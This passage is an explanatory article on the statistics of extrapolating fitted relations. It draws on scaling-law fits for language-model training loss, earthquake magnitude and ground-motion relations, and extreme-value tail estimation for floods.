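All the entries are factors, and the three middle columns are 95% intervals, with s at 0.2 throughout. With ten observations, the interval at 10⁴ is wide enough to contain the shifted line, but a new observation would fall outside it about 30% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A hundred observations over the same range make the problem worse, because the interval shrinks to a factor of 2.8 and the shifted line lies well outside it.

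The fourth column shows how much of the precision comes from assuming a straight line. Adding a squared term, which lets the line bend, leaves the interval nearly the same at the centre but widens it at 10⁴ from a factor of 7 to a factor of 4,800. Ten observations over two powers of ten provide almost no information about an input of 10⁴ unless there is already reason to believe that the relation is a power law. Parabolas extrapolate badly, so this result does not justify fitting one. The reason for a straight line has to come from outside the fit, such as from physics or similar systems observed over a wider range.

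### Three fitting errors that grow with distance

Least squares treats the inputs as exact. If they contain random errors, the fitted line is too flat, because the errors spread the points sideways without any matching change in y. With many observations,

fitted slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + v)

where V is the variance of the true inputs and v is the variance of their errors. In the ten-point example V is 0.41. If each recorded input is typically wrong by a factor of two (a standard deviation of 0.3 in log₁₀), v is 0.09 and a true slope of 1 becomes about 0.82. The fitted line is then too low by a factor of 1.5 at the edge of the data, which the scatter could easily hide. It is too low by a factor of 3.5 at 10⁴ and 8 at 10⁶. An analyst who knows v can correct the slope by dividing by V/(V + v).

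Earthquake magnitudes are estimates, so noise in them can flatten a relation fitted to them. The numbers of parameters and tokens in a developer's own training runs don't have this problem, because the developer sets them. But performance on particular tasks often scales erratically with size, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers avoid this by predicting performance from training loss. Loss is measured, so its noise can also flatten the fitted relation.

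The direction of the regression also matters. Fitting y to x minimises the vertical gaps between the points and the line, while fitting x to y minimises the horizontal ones. Drawn on the same axes, the second line is steeper by a factor of 1/r², where r is the correlation between x and y. The two lines cross at the average point and move steadily apart on either side. If the first line has a slope of 1 in the ten-point example, r² is 0.93 and the second line has a slope of 1.08. The lines then differ by a factor of 1.7 at 10⁴ and 2.5 at 10⁶. If the first slope is 0.5 and the scatter is the same, the correlation is weaker and the lines differ by a factor of 6 at 10⁶.

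When both quantities vary naturally, the analyst should fit the one to be predicted against the one that will be known. For example, a geologist who estimates magnitude from the length of a fault rupture should not take a relation fitted to predict length from magnitude and solve it backwards. But in a designed experiment, such as when a developer chooses the compute for each run and measures the loss, the developer should fit loss to compute. The developer can then solve that fit for the compute needed to reach a given loss, though the answer still needs an interval.

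The third error occurs when the analyst converts the result back from logarithms. Converting a fitted value back gives the median of y, which is below the mean, as in the 1979 earthquake relation. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the mean is higher by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. A standard deviation of 0.2 in log₁₀ is a σ of 0.46, which gives a correction of 11%. To allow for uncertainty about the line as well, the analyst has to use the full width of the prediction distribution. If that distribution is treated as a bell curve, the factor is 1.12 at the centre, 1.4 at 10⁴ and 2.2 at 10⁶. The median is fine for a typical case, but a budget for expected losses has to be based on the mean, which can be more than twice the median far from the data.

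### Training loss has a floor

Training-loss curves are harder to extrapolate because only the loss above the floor follows a power law, so developers have to estimate both the floor and the exponent from the same runs. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that omitting the floor from the fit can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size.

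Suppose the floor is 1.7 and the loss above it halves, from 1.0 to 0.5, over a hundredfold increase in compute. The true exponent is 0.15, but a straight line through the total losses, 2.7 and 2.2, on log-log axes gives an exponent of 0.044. After a further ten-thousandfold increase in compute, the true loss is about 1.83, while the straight line predicts 1.46, which is below the floor.

Including the floor removes this bias but adds uncertainty. A higher floor with a steeper decline can match the data almost as well as a lower floor with a gentler one, and the two predictions separate only at larger scales. Zhao and Ren use a 90% band to show how the uncertainty in a loss forecast grows, but they assume that the floor is known and that the power law continues.

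Small training runs can also have errors that depend on their size. Developers tune hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, by trying many combinations and keeping the best. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A short search is therefore more likely to leave the small models badly tuned. Their losses are then too high, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast for large models too optimistic. The prediction interval doesn't account for this because it is calculated as if errors average to zero at every size.

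Lourie's team fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no scaling law with 4 combinations at each size, and they still couldn't estimate one reliably with 16. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. They still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and they prefer to use small runs for qualitative conclusions about how a design scales.

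### The Chinchilla confidence intervals

Hoffmann and colleagues published uncertainties that were far too small. In their third method, they fitted the formula for training loss to all the runs together and found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.454, with a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this result. They reconstructed the runs from a published figure, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss, to within about 0.01, from its colour. They then refitted the formula to 240 of these runs.

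They measured uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the observations with replacement, refitting the formula to each, and recording how much the constants vary. Their exponent was 0.513, with an 80% confidence interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

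One of the original work's lead authors later explained the cause. The fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the resulting values were so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum. It also stopped early in every bootstrap refit, so the constants barely moved from their starting values. This made the interval narrow, and its width had almost nothing to do with the data.

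The early stop also affected the constants themselves:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

For Gopher's compute budget, the refitted constants give a best model size of about 72 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. The new figure is close to Chinchilla's size. The three methods seemed to conflict largely because the optimisation had not finished.

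The two fits differ more as forecasts of loss. With the best split between parameters and text, the original constants predict that reaching a loss of 1.9 takes about 10²⁴ operations, while the refitted ones predict about 2 × 10²⁵, some twenty times as many. No amount of compute reaches a loss of 1.8 under the refitted constants, because it lies below their floor, although the original constants allow it. The refitted constants are the better fit, but their floor is still uncertain. Its standard error is 0.03, more than a third of the distance between the floor and 1.9.

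Besiroglu and colleagues also traced part of the poor fit to rounding. The original paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. For 10¹¹ tokens, this raises the data term by about 13%, and the percentage error grows with the number of tokens because β is the exponent on that number. A reviewer should therefore recalculate a forecast with unrounded constants.

Sun and Xiao (2026) have since independently reproduced the corrected interval in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, using software that decodes a figure's drawing instructions. This supports the statistical correction, but it can't reveal errors in the training runs because the data again came from the published figure.

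Even a bootstrap that works properly measures only how much the constants would vary with a different sample of runs. It assumes the formula is correct, and it omits the scatter of a new run unless the analyst adds it. It also needs enough data to resample. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls a bootstrap on three points essentially degenerate, because three points leave a fitted line almost no freedom to vary. The paper uses four points and interprets the result as uncertainty about which stretch of the data to fit.

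### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even a correct optimiser returns only one set of constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how much a forecast could change with another set that fits the same runs at least as well. Statisticians call the existence of many such sets the Rashomon effect.

They first fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues in the standard way. They ran an optimiser from each point on a grid of possible constants, let it adjust the constants until the fit stopped improving, and kept the best result. The grid had five values for each of the five constants, or 3,125 starting points. The fitting loss, which measures the mismatch between the formula and the data, has several local minima, so this search can miss the lowest one.

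Next, they took the fitting loss that the standard method had reached as a threshold. Among all the constants with a fitting loss no higher than that, they searched for the ones with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest run, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. This distance is realistic, since it is not much longer than the extrapolation behind Chinchilla. They repeated the procedure on four sets of training runs:

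| Set | Runs in the fit | Compute, in operations | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple DCLM | 149 | 1.05 × 10¹⁸ to 3.83 × 10²² | 17 million to 17 billion parameters |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.28 × 10¹⁸ to 3.64 × 10²⁰ | Open suite, with seven larger runs kept out |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ | Losses read from published figures |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² | Losses read from published figures |

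In the set with the narrowest range, the two extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. In the set with the widest range, they differed by a factor of 146, which on the same hardware is the difference between a month of training and twelve years. The factors are large partly because loss falls slowly with compute. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, lowering the target loss by 0.01 at Gopher's budget requires about 45% more compute.

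Some of this range comes from imperfect optimisation. If the standard method stops well above the lowest possible fitting loss, the threshold is too loose and admits constants that a better search would have excluded. To measure this effect, Mlodozeniec and Frei needed the true minimum, which an ordinary optimiser can't establish, so they used branch and bound. This method works on boxes, each defined by a range for every constant.

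They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss for every run in the data. The lowest and highest predictions within a box are then at two opposite corners. If an observed loss lies outside that range, every set of constants in the box must miss it by at least its distance from the range. Combining these distances over all runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. The program discards the box if this bound is worse than the best fit found so far, and otherwise splits it in two and checks each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

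The standard fits were between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Finer grids usually helped, but on the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

The rest of the range comes from ambiguity in the data, which no optimiser can remove. Mlodozeniec and Frei demonstrated this by fitting a simpler formula, with three constants, to ten artificial runs. Two fits were both provably within 1% of the lowest fitting loss, but the compute they predicted would be needed at 300 times the range of the data differed by a factor of 74.6. They had made the data ambiguous on purpose, by joining two power laws with different exponents and adding 2% noise, so the example does not show how often such large differences occur.

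For the real runs, they couldn't completely separate the two causes. They didn't have the computing budget to prove the limits of the forecast for five constants at such small tolerances, so the factors of 14 and 146 come from a local search. The true ranges for the same thresholds could be wider than this but not narrower. Still, the range in every set was at least 14-fold, and in one of the four sets the standard fit was only 2% above the minimum. In that set, fits within 2% of the best possible give forecasts that differ by a factor of 14 or more.

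A difference of 2% is also too small to rule out with these data. With this fitting loss, and if the runs are independent, a standard likelihood test at the 95% level accepts constants whose loss is up to roughly 4% above the minimum for 149 runs and 7% for 81. A fit with a loss 180% above the minimum is far outside that region, and a better optimiser might remove much of the range in that set.

### Rival formulas and what to demand

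Mlodozeniec and Frei varied the constants but kept one formula. Different formulas can also agree on the data and diverge beyond it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared two recommendations for splitting compute between model size and training text, one from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and the later Chinchilla recommendation. They assumed that the Chinchilla law was correct. The two splits were about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's team had tested. Their efficiency diverged only at larger scales, where developers were about to spend far more money.

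*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a formula that behaves like the one from Hoffmann and colleagues when text is plentiful and the model sees each token once. For a fixed amount of text, the older formula predicts that a bigger model always performs at least slightly better, while the new one predicts that performance gets worse beyond some size. Runs with plenty of text can't show which prediction is right, but a developer short of text would reach opposite conclusions about whether to enlarge a model past that size, depending on the formula.

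They also fitted several formulas to the same runs and tested them on the held-out tenth that used the most compute. For small language models trained on simple stories, three of the older formulas had typical errors of 0.08, 0.17 and 0.33 in the logarithm of the loss. On the Chinchilla data, two of these formulas had similar errors, 0.019 and 0.023. The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons, but the small language models were one of the exceptions, so nobody could have chosen the best formula for every case in advance.

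How well a curve fits the data can sometimes rule it out. In all but one of the cases that Barkeshli and colleagues examined, a power law with a floor had a squared error at least five times smaller than an exponential curve with a floor. They also found that a small neural network fitted the losses better than the Hoffmann formula, and they used the network to fill in values between their runs. That is a sensible use of a flexible curve, but the network's accuracy between those runs is no evidence that it would be accurate for runs a hundred times larger.

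A reviewer should therefore ask for the range of forecasts over all the near-equal fits of each formula that is plausible on other grounds, rather than the single best fit with an error bar. The analyst has to state how close to the best a fit must be to count. This threshold should be looser when there are few observations. For a straight line through ten points, a 95% test accepts any line whose sum of squared gaps is up to about twice the minimum. For a formula with five constants and a hundred observations, the limit is about 12% above the minimum. If the decision concerns a single new case, the forecast range should also include scatter. The analyst should express the result in the units of the decision, because a range of losses that looks narrow can correspond to a wide range of budgets.

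If the decision differs between the two ends of that range, refitting the same data won't settle it, but a new observation in the right place might. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a method that chooses the next training run by how much it is expected to narrow the forecast relative to the run's cost. In the ten-point example, one more observation at an input of 10⁴ would reduce the interval at 10⁶ from a factor of 17 to about 6. Getting the same reduction from inputs between 1 and 100 would take about 18 more observations, and none of them could reveal a change of slope beyond 100.

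## Where fitted relations change form

A regime change is a point beyond which a different mechanism determines the outcome and the fitted relation no longer holds. Prediction intervals don't account for regime changes, so a reviewer has to ask what could change between the last observation and the case of interest.

A fitted relation often changes form when one quantity reaches its limit while another can still grow. For example, an earthquake rupture that reaches the bottom of the brittle crust can only get longer, and a developer who runs out of new training text can only enlarge the model.

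A response can also saturate, meaning it stops rising while the input keeps rising. Test scores saturate at 100%. The older earthquake magnitude scales also saturate for the largest earthquakes, which the seismologist Thomas C. Hanks attributes to instruments that record only a limited band of frequencies. *Ultralong Period Seismic Study of the December 2004 Indian Ocean Earthquake* (Stein and Okal, 2007) used the slowest vibrations of the whole Earth to show that the Sumatra–Andaman earthquake of December 2004 had a magnitude of 9.3, much larger than surface waves had indicated.

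Some responses appear only once the input crosses a threshold. In the Crater equation, a projectile slower than V\* does not break the tile's coating, so tests below that speed would show no damage, and a curve fitted to them would predict none at any speed. A new mechanism can also change the relation. When a river overtops its banks, the water spreads across the floodplain, and its level rises much more slowly as the flow increases.

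### Ruptures that reach the bottom of the crust

Geologists often estimate the magnitude of a future earthquake from the area of fault that could rupture. For strike-slip faults, whose two sides slide past each other horizontally, a widely used relation from 1994 is a single straight line, M = 1.02·log A + 3.98, with A in square kilometres. Hanks and Bakun (2002), in *A Bilinear Source-Scaling Model for M–log A Observations of Continental Earthquakes*, noticed that it underestimates the largest earthquakes and replaced it with a relation in two parts:

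M = log A + 3.98,  for A up to 537 km²

M = (4/3)·log A + 3.07,  for A above 537 km²

They fitted the two constants, 3.98 and 3.07, but took the slopes from physics. An earthquake's seismic moment, a measure of its size, is the stiffness of the rock times the average slip times the rupture area. Magnitude is two-thirds of the logarithm of the moment, plus a constant. A small rupture is roughly circular and grows in two dimensions, with slip proportional to its radius. The moment therefore grows as the radius cubed, or as A^(3/2), where A is the rupture area. Multiplying the exponent 3/2 by two-thirds gives a slope of 1 for magnitude against log A.

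The brittle crust on continents is about 15 km thick. Once a rupture spans that thickness, the area A can grow only through length. If the slip then stayed constant, the moment would grow in proportion to A and the slope would fall to 2/3. If the slip kept growing with length, the moment would grow as A² and the slope would rise to 4/3. Hanks and Bakun chose the second possibility because the large earthquakes lie above the old line. Slip measurements also support it, with average slip of about 2 cm per kilometre of fault length.

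For a rupture of 5,000 km², the possibilities give:

| Beyond 537 km² | Slope | Magnitude at 5,000 km² | Energy, relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip stays constant | 2/3 | 7.36 | 0.33 |
| No change | 1 | 7.68 | 1 |
| Slip grows with length | 4/3 | 8.00 | 3.1 |

One unit of magnitude corresponds to about 32 times the energy, so the gap of 0.32 between the two parts of the Hanks and Bakun relation is a factor of three in energy. The top row starts from magnitude 6.71, where the two parts meet. An analyst can use the thickness of the crust to estimate roughly where a break will occur, but not whether the old line will be too high or too low beyond it.

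The evidence for the upper part is thin. Only 20 of the earthquakes had ruptures above 537 km². Hanks and Bakun measured the fit by dividing each error by its expected size, squaring the results and adding them up. Scatter alone should give a total of about 20. The old line gave 25.2 and the new one 19.0, so the new line fits better, but this doesn't prove the old one wrong. The eight largest earthquakes all lay above the old line. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. The old line's total for those eight was still only 6.59, less than the 8 expected from scatter, because squaring removes the sign of each error. A reviewer should therefore also plot the errors against size and look for a run of one sign at the end from which the extrapolation starts.

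Hanks and Bakun had added five of those eight earthquakes themselves, with assumed fault widths. They tended to assume large widths, which moves the points towards the old line and biases the comparison against their own model. They also found that they could not locate the break precisely from the data. When they used round values for the physical constants, their theoretical lines crossed at 1,000 km² instead of 537 km².

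Hanks and Bakun (2008), in *M-log A observations for recent large earthquakes*, added seven large earthquakes that happened after 1994, and the relation hardly changed. According to USGS (2007), the committee preparing California's earthquake forecast gave the two-part relation only half the weight and gave the other half to a single line with a slope of 1 and a higher constant, M = log A + 4.2, which fits the large earthquakes about equally well. The magnitudes from the two relations differ by 0.1 at 5,000 km² and by 0.2 at 10,000 km². There may also be another break. Hanks and Bakun mention a proposal that slip stops growing once a rupture is ten times as long as it is wide. For a width of 15 km, that length is 150 km, and a rupture of 5,000 km² would be 333 km long. They saw no such effect, but their data were not directly comparable with those behind the proposal.

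In a hazard study, an error in the magnitude of large earthquakes can also cause the opposite error in their frequency. Underestimating a magnitude by 0.2 halves the estimated moment, so an analyst who makes the earthquakes on a fault add up to the known plate motion would need twice as many of them.

### The Tohoku earthquake

Where one plate slides beneath another, the fault slopes gently and can be much wider than 15 km before it leaves the brittle rock. These subduction zones produce the largest earthquakes, and the continental relation does not limit them. Ruff and Kanamori (1980), in *Seismicity and the subduction process*, looked for something that would. They compared the largest earthquake known in each zone with several of its physical features, including the depth of the sinking plate, and kept two of them in a linear regression:

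M = 7.96 − 0.00889·T + 0.134·V

T is the age of the sinking plate in millions of years, and V is the speed at which the plates converge, in centimetres a year. Magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to occur only where a plate younger than 80 million years was sinking faster than 5 cm a year. This pattern was plausible because young sea floor is warmer and more buoyant, so it should press harder against the plate above and lock the fault more firmly.

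The sea floor off north-east Japan is about 140 million years old, according to Scientific American's *Japan's Giant Shock Rattles Ideas about Earthquake Behavior*. For that age and a speed of 9 cm a year, the formula gives a magnitude of 7.9, and a summary compiled after the earthquake lists 8.2 for this approach. The earthquake that struck on 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0, with about 45 times the energy of a 7.9 and 16 times that of an 8.2. Its tsunami overtopped seawalls 10 metres high, and nearly 20,000 people died. Japan's official hazard map, which had proposed 7.7 for the area, also contributed to the surprise. But the formula made the lack of a magnitude 9 in the local record look like a property of the fault.

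The relation was fitted to at most a few dozen points, one for each subduction zone. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and seismometers date from the 1880s. Plate motion suggests that an earthquake like the one off Sumatra in 2004 happens there about every 500 years. A century of records has an 18% chance of containing one, so for many zones the "largest earthquake" in the fit was only the largest of the past hundred years. The sea floor off north-east Japan is about as old as sea floor gets, which puts that zone near the upper end of the range for plate age, but the extrapolation in time was longer because people used a short record to judge the largest earthquake a zone could ever produce.

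The larger earthquakes also differ in that several segments of a subduction zone break together, while usually only one breaks at a time. The Sumatra earthquake was one of these multi-segment ruptures, in a zone of old sea floor and slow convergence where the formula gave a maximum of about magnitude 8. Stein and Okal then repeated the comparison with better plate speeds and more old earthquakes, and the correlation disappeared. Their result came four years before the Tohoku earthquake, too late for planners to have acted on it.

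Plate motion provided a better constraint, because over a long enough time the slip in earthquakes has to account for all of it except any part that happens without earthquakes. Kagan and Jackson (2013), in *Tohoku earthquake*, used this to estimate corner magnitudes, beyond which earthquakes become much rarer than the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts. They got 9.0 to 9.7 for all subduction zones, with no statistically significant differences among them. An estimate from 2004 had already put the figure at 9.6. Unlike the 1980 regression, this method doesn't depend on the largest earthquake in a zone having been recorded.

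### Ground-motion models that held

Some relations hold at the large end. Douglas and Boore (2017), in *Peak ground accelerations from large (M ≥ 7.2) shallow crustal earthquakes*, compared 1,895 records of peak ground acceleration (PGA) from 38 earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 to 7.9 with eight recent ground-motion models. Many of the records came from old field reports, some of which gave only a peak value because nobody had digitised the trace.

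With records out to 400 km, every model's average error was under 20%, and four models had average errors under 10%. Five models showed no trend with magnitude. The other three were fitted without data above magnitude 7.6, and above that magnitude two drifted slightly towards predicting too high and one towards predicting too low.

This was only partly a test on new data. Twenty-three of the 38 earthquakes were not in the database used to fit four of the models, but 1,224 of the records, almost two-thirds, came from that database. Douglas and Boore therefore repeated the comparison using only the other 671 records. The average errors were similar, at most about 22% for records within 400 km and 30% within 220 km. For those four models, the test involved no extrapolation in magnitude, because their database contained two earthquakes of magnitude 7.9. For the models without data above 7.6,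 the extrapolation was only 0.3 units, or about three times the energy.

The fit was worse close to the fault, where designers have most reason to worry. Within about 10 km, the models tended to overpredict shaking by up to 40%, and their developers had few records from such distances. The scatter between earthquakes was also larger than in most models. In one model, the standard deviation of this scatter was 0.35 in ln PGA, but in the records it was 0.49. Leaving out two earthquakes reduced the observed value to 0.37. One of the two, at Bhuj in India, happened in an old, stable part of a continent, where the models were never meant to apply. That is a good reason to exclude it, but anyone applying the model elsewhere must then be able to show that their site is not in a similar setting.

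The results were good partly because the models already contained a change of form. In the 1979 relation, each unit of magnitude multiplies PGA by 2.4 without limit, so the median at 10 km rises from 0.376 g at magnitude 6.5 to 1.36 g at magnitude 8. Real shaking close to a fault rises less, because a site near a long rupture gets most of its peak shaking from the nearest stretch. Another 100 km of rupture further away mainly makes the shaking last longer. Many newer models have a hinge magnitude, above which the predicted shaking rises more slowly.

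In *Application-driven Ground Motion Prediction Equation for Seismic Hazard Assessments*, Bindi, Cotton and colleagues (2017) developed a model for Germany and found that a hinge between magnitudes 6.0 and 6.2 fitted their data best. They set it at 6.5 to keep it away from the smaller earthquakes that dominate the hazard in Germany. They also calculated how the uncertainty of the median grows outside the well-sampled magnitudes, especially above 7, and advised against using the model for hazard from earthquakes above 7.4.

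Modern models also measure distance to the whole rupture instead of to a single point such as the epicentre, which accounts for some of the effect of size. Once shaking has nearly saturated, the curve is nearly flat, so an error in the magnitude term has little effect on the prediction. Douglas and Boore did not test these features separately, so their comparison can't show how much of the success came from physics and how much from having data close to the cases they tested. One model may have done well by accident. It matched the strong shaking beyond 200 km in the Bhuj and Wenchuan earthquakes, although its developers had used no data from those distances. It has no term for the energy that waves lose in rock, and in those two earthquakes the waves crossed old crust that absorbs little. In ordinary active regions, the same omission would be a disadvantage.

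### Task scores and training loss

A language model's loss can fall smoothly with compute while its scores on tasks jump, stall or even decline. Part of this comes from how people score the tasks. Suppose that an answer is 20 tokens long, that a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, and that the answer counts only if all 20 are right:

| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token | Chance of a correct answer |
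|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | 60% |

The loss roughly halves at each step, but the score stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. Researchers disagree over how many apparent jumps come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring and how many reflect a real change in the model once its loss falls below some level. Either way, the jump matters to a user who needs the complete answer. The forecaster can still do better by predicting the chance of getting each token right and converting it to a chance for the whole answer, as long as the error is converted too. A range of 90% to 92% per token becomes 12% to 19% for the whole answer.

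Multiple-choice questions also have a threshold, because a model scores only when it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If it raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 24% while a wrong option stays at 40%, its loss improves but its score stays the same. A benchmark combines the scores from many such questions, whose thresholds can lie at different scales. If the thresholds are spread out, the total score rises smoothly. If half the questions are easy and half very hard, the score stalls between the two groups. The score can also fall if larger models become better at reproducing a common mistake that appears among the wrong options.

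Opinions about forecasting these scores have differed sharply. Several researchers, including Lourie and others in a 2025 paper that preceded *Small-Scale Experiments*, had judged task scores too noisy and unreliable to extrapolate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, disagreed on the basis of 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve benchmarks. They modelled the accuracy Q directly from compute C:

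−log Q = A/C^α

In the 20-token example, −ln Q is exactly 20 times the loss per token. If that loss follows a power law that falls towards zero, the example gives the same formula that Krajewski and colleagues used, although they chose it because it described their data. For multiple-choice tasks, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero.

They fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The mean error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 for SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An error in points can look small when the score is low. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but the models solved only about 11% of the problems, so the relative error was 13%.

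The result is good evidence for short forecasts within one family of models. The fit covered a 2,000-fold range of compute and the forecast went less than sevenfold beyond it, a much shorter extrapolation than the one behind Chinchilla. The models also shared an architecture and a training recipe. Most importantly, Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, because small differences there are mostly noise. That is sensible for fitting the curve, but it leaves the method nothing to fit on tasks where every small model scores near chance, which are the tasks where a sudden rise would be most surprising.

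The formula also assumes that enough compute leads to a perfect score. Some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers, so a good model's score may level off below 100%. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower maximum score for these benchmarks.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of tasks, 66 in all, and argue that no simple formula can describe how all of them scale. They tested logistic (S-shaped) curves that convert loss into a task score, using the true loss of each later checkpoint so that any error came from the conversion. The average error was still 3.6 points. Errors were about four times as large for model families outside the fit, including one with a different architecture, as for new runs of models in the fit.

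Their alternative is a neural network that predicts a run's outcome from its early scores and its losses on individual tokens, with an average error of 2.0 points. Because it needs data from the first 20% of the run, a developer could use it to decide whether to continue a large run, but not whether to start one.

### Broken power laws

Some researchers build the change of form into the formula. A broken power law consists of straight segments on logarithmic axes, joined by smooth bends. With one break it is

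y = a + b·C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here a is a limit that y approaches, and d is the compute at which the break occurs. Well below d, the last bracket is close to 1, and the part of y above a falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. Smaller values of f make the break sharper. Each further break adds three constants, for its position, sharpness and change of slope.

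*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to several inputs at once, such as model size, training text and learning rate, and reports more accurate extrapolations than rival formulas gave. Krajewski and colleagues found the extra constants less useful on their twelve benchmarks. The broken power law had a mean error of 2.5 points, against 2.0 for the simple power law, and each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks.

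Fitting a break requires data on both sides of it. Suppose the exponent will change by 0.3 at ten times the compute of the largest run, with a fairly sharp bend (f = 0.25). At the largest run, the bracket lowers the prediction by less than a thousandth of one percent, far too little to measure. At a thousand times the largest run, it lowers the prediction by a factor of four. A fitting program will still return values for d and c₁, but they will reflect noise or the program's starting values. With a very gradual bend (f = 1), the effect at the largest run is 2.8%, which careful measurements might detect. Even then, a slightly different exponent or limit could account for most of the effect.

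Information about a break beyond the data has to come from somewhere else. The California committee estimated how deep ruptures can reach by finding the depth above which 99% of small earthquakes occur. An analyst can measure that depth even on a fault with no large earthquake in recorded history. For a benchmark, the analyst usually knows the score from guessing and can estimate the ceiling by checking the answer key, but has no comparable way to find the compute at which scores on a task will start to improve. The remaining option is to place breaks by hand at several points beyond the data, including some that steepen the slope and some that flatten it, and report how far each one moves the forecast.

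## Estimating events rarer than any on record

Even without a regime change, the probability of an outcome rarer than any in the data depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that covers the most extreme values. Analysts usually fit the distribution to the average and spread of the observations, which depend mostly on values near the middle.

Two distributions can agree closely in the middle and differ greatly in the tail. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 looks much the same as a logistic curve with a scale of 0.588 when both are centered at zero. For any value, the two probabilities of exceeding it differ by less than one percentage point, and fifty observations would rarely show which curve is right. But only one draw in a million from the bell curve exceeds 4.75, compared with about 300 in a million from the logistic curve.

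Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with tails, avoids this problem by leaving the ordinary observations out of the fit.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

The analyst chooses a threshold and keeps only the observations above it. The amount by which an observation passes the threshold is its excess. The generalized Pareto distribution gives the chance that an excess is larger than y:

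P(excess > y) = (1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time the excess y grows by σ. The tail is heavier when ξ is positive, eventually falling off as a power law, and ends at σ/|ξ| above the threshold when ξ is negative.

Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975 proved the theorem behind this formula. For a very wide class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The theorem establishes the form of the tail, but not the value of its shape parameter or how high the threshold must be. Convergence can be slow. The lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, has a limiting shape parameter of 0. But with the standard deviation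 of 0.57 from the 1979 earthquake relation, its tail still behaves as if the parameter were 0.07 to 0.09 anywhere from two to five standard deviations above the median.

The usual fit also assumes that the excesses are independent and that their distribution stays the same over time. A storm that keeps a river above the threshold for three days is one flood, so analysts keep only the highest value from each cluster. New levees or a changing climate alter the distribution. The choice of threshold is a compromise, because a low one lets ordinary floods influence the shape and a high one leaves few floods to fit. Analysts can check the fit by refitting the distribution at several thresholds. If the formula holds, the shape stays the same apart from noise, and the scale changes by ξ times the rise in the threshold.

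Suppose a river passes its threshold once a year on average. The level that it exceeds once in T years, measured from the threshold, is

y = (σ/ξ)·(T^ξ − 1),  or σ·ln T when ξ = 0

The three tails below have the same 50-year level:

| Shape ξ | Scale σ | 10-year level | 50-year level | 1,000-year level | 10,000-year level | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.21 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 12.1 |
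| 0 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 9.2 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 17.5 | none |

The probabilities differ even more. A dam that can withstand a flood of 9.2 units faces a larger one once in 10,000 years if the shape is 0, about every 790 years if it is 0.2, and about every 1.7 million years if it is −0.1.

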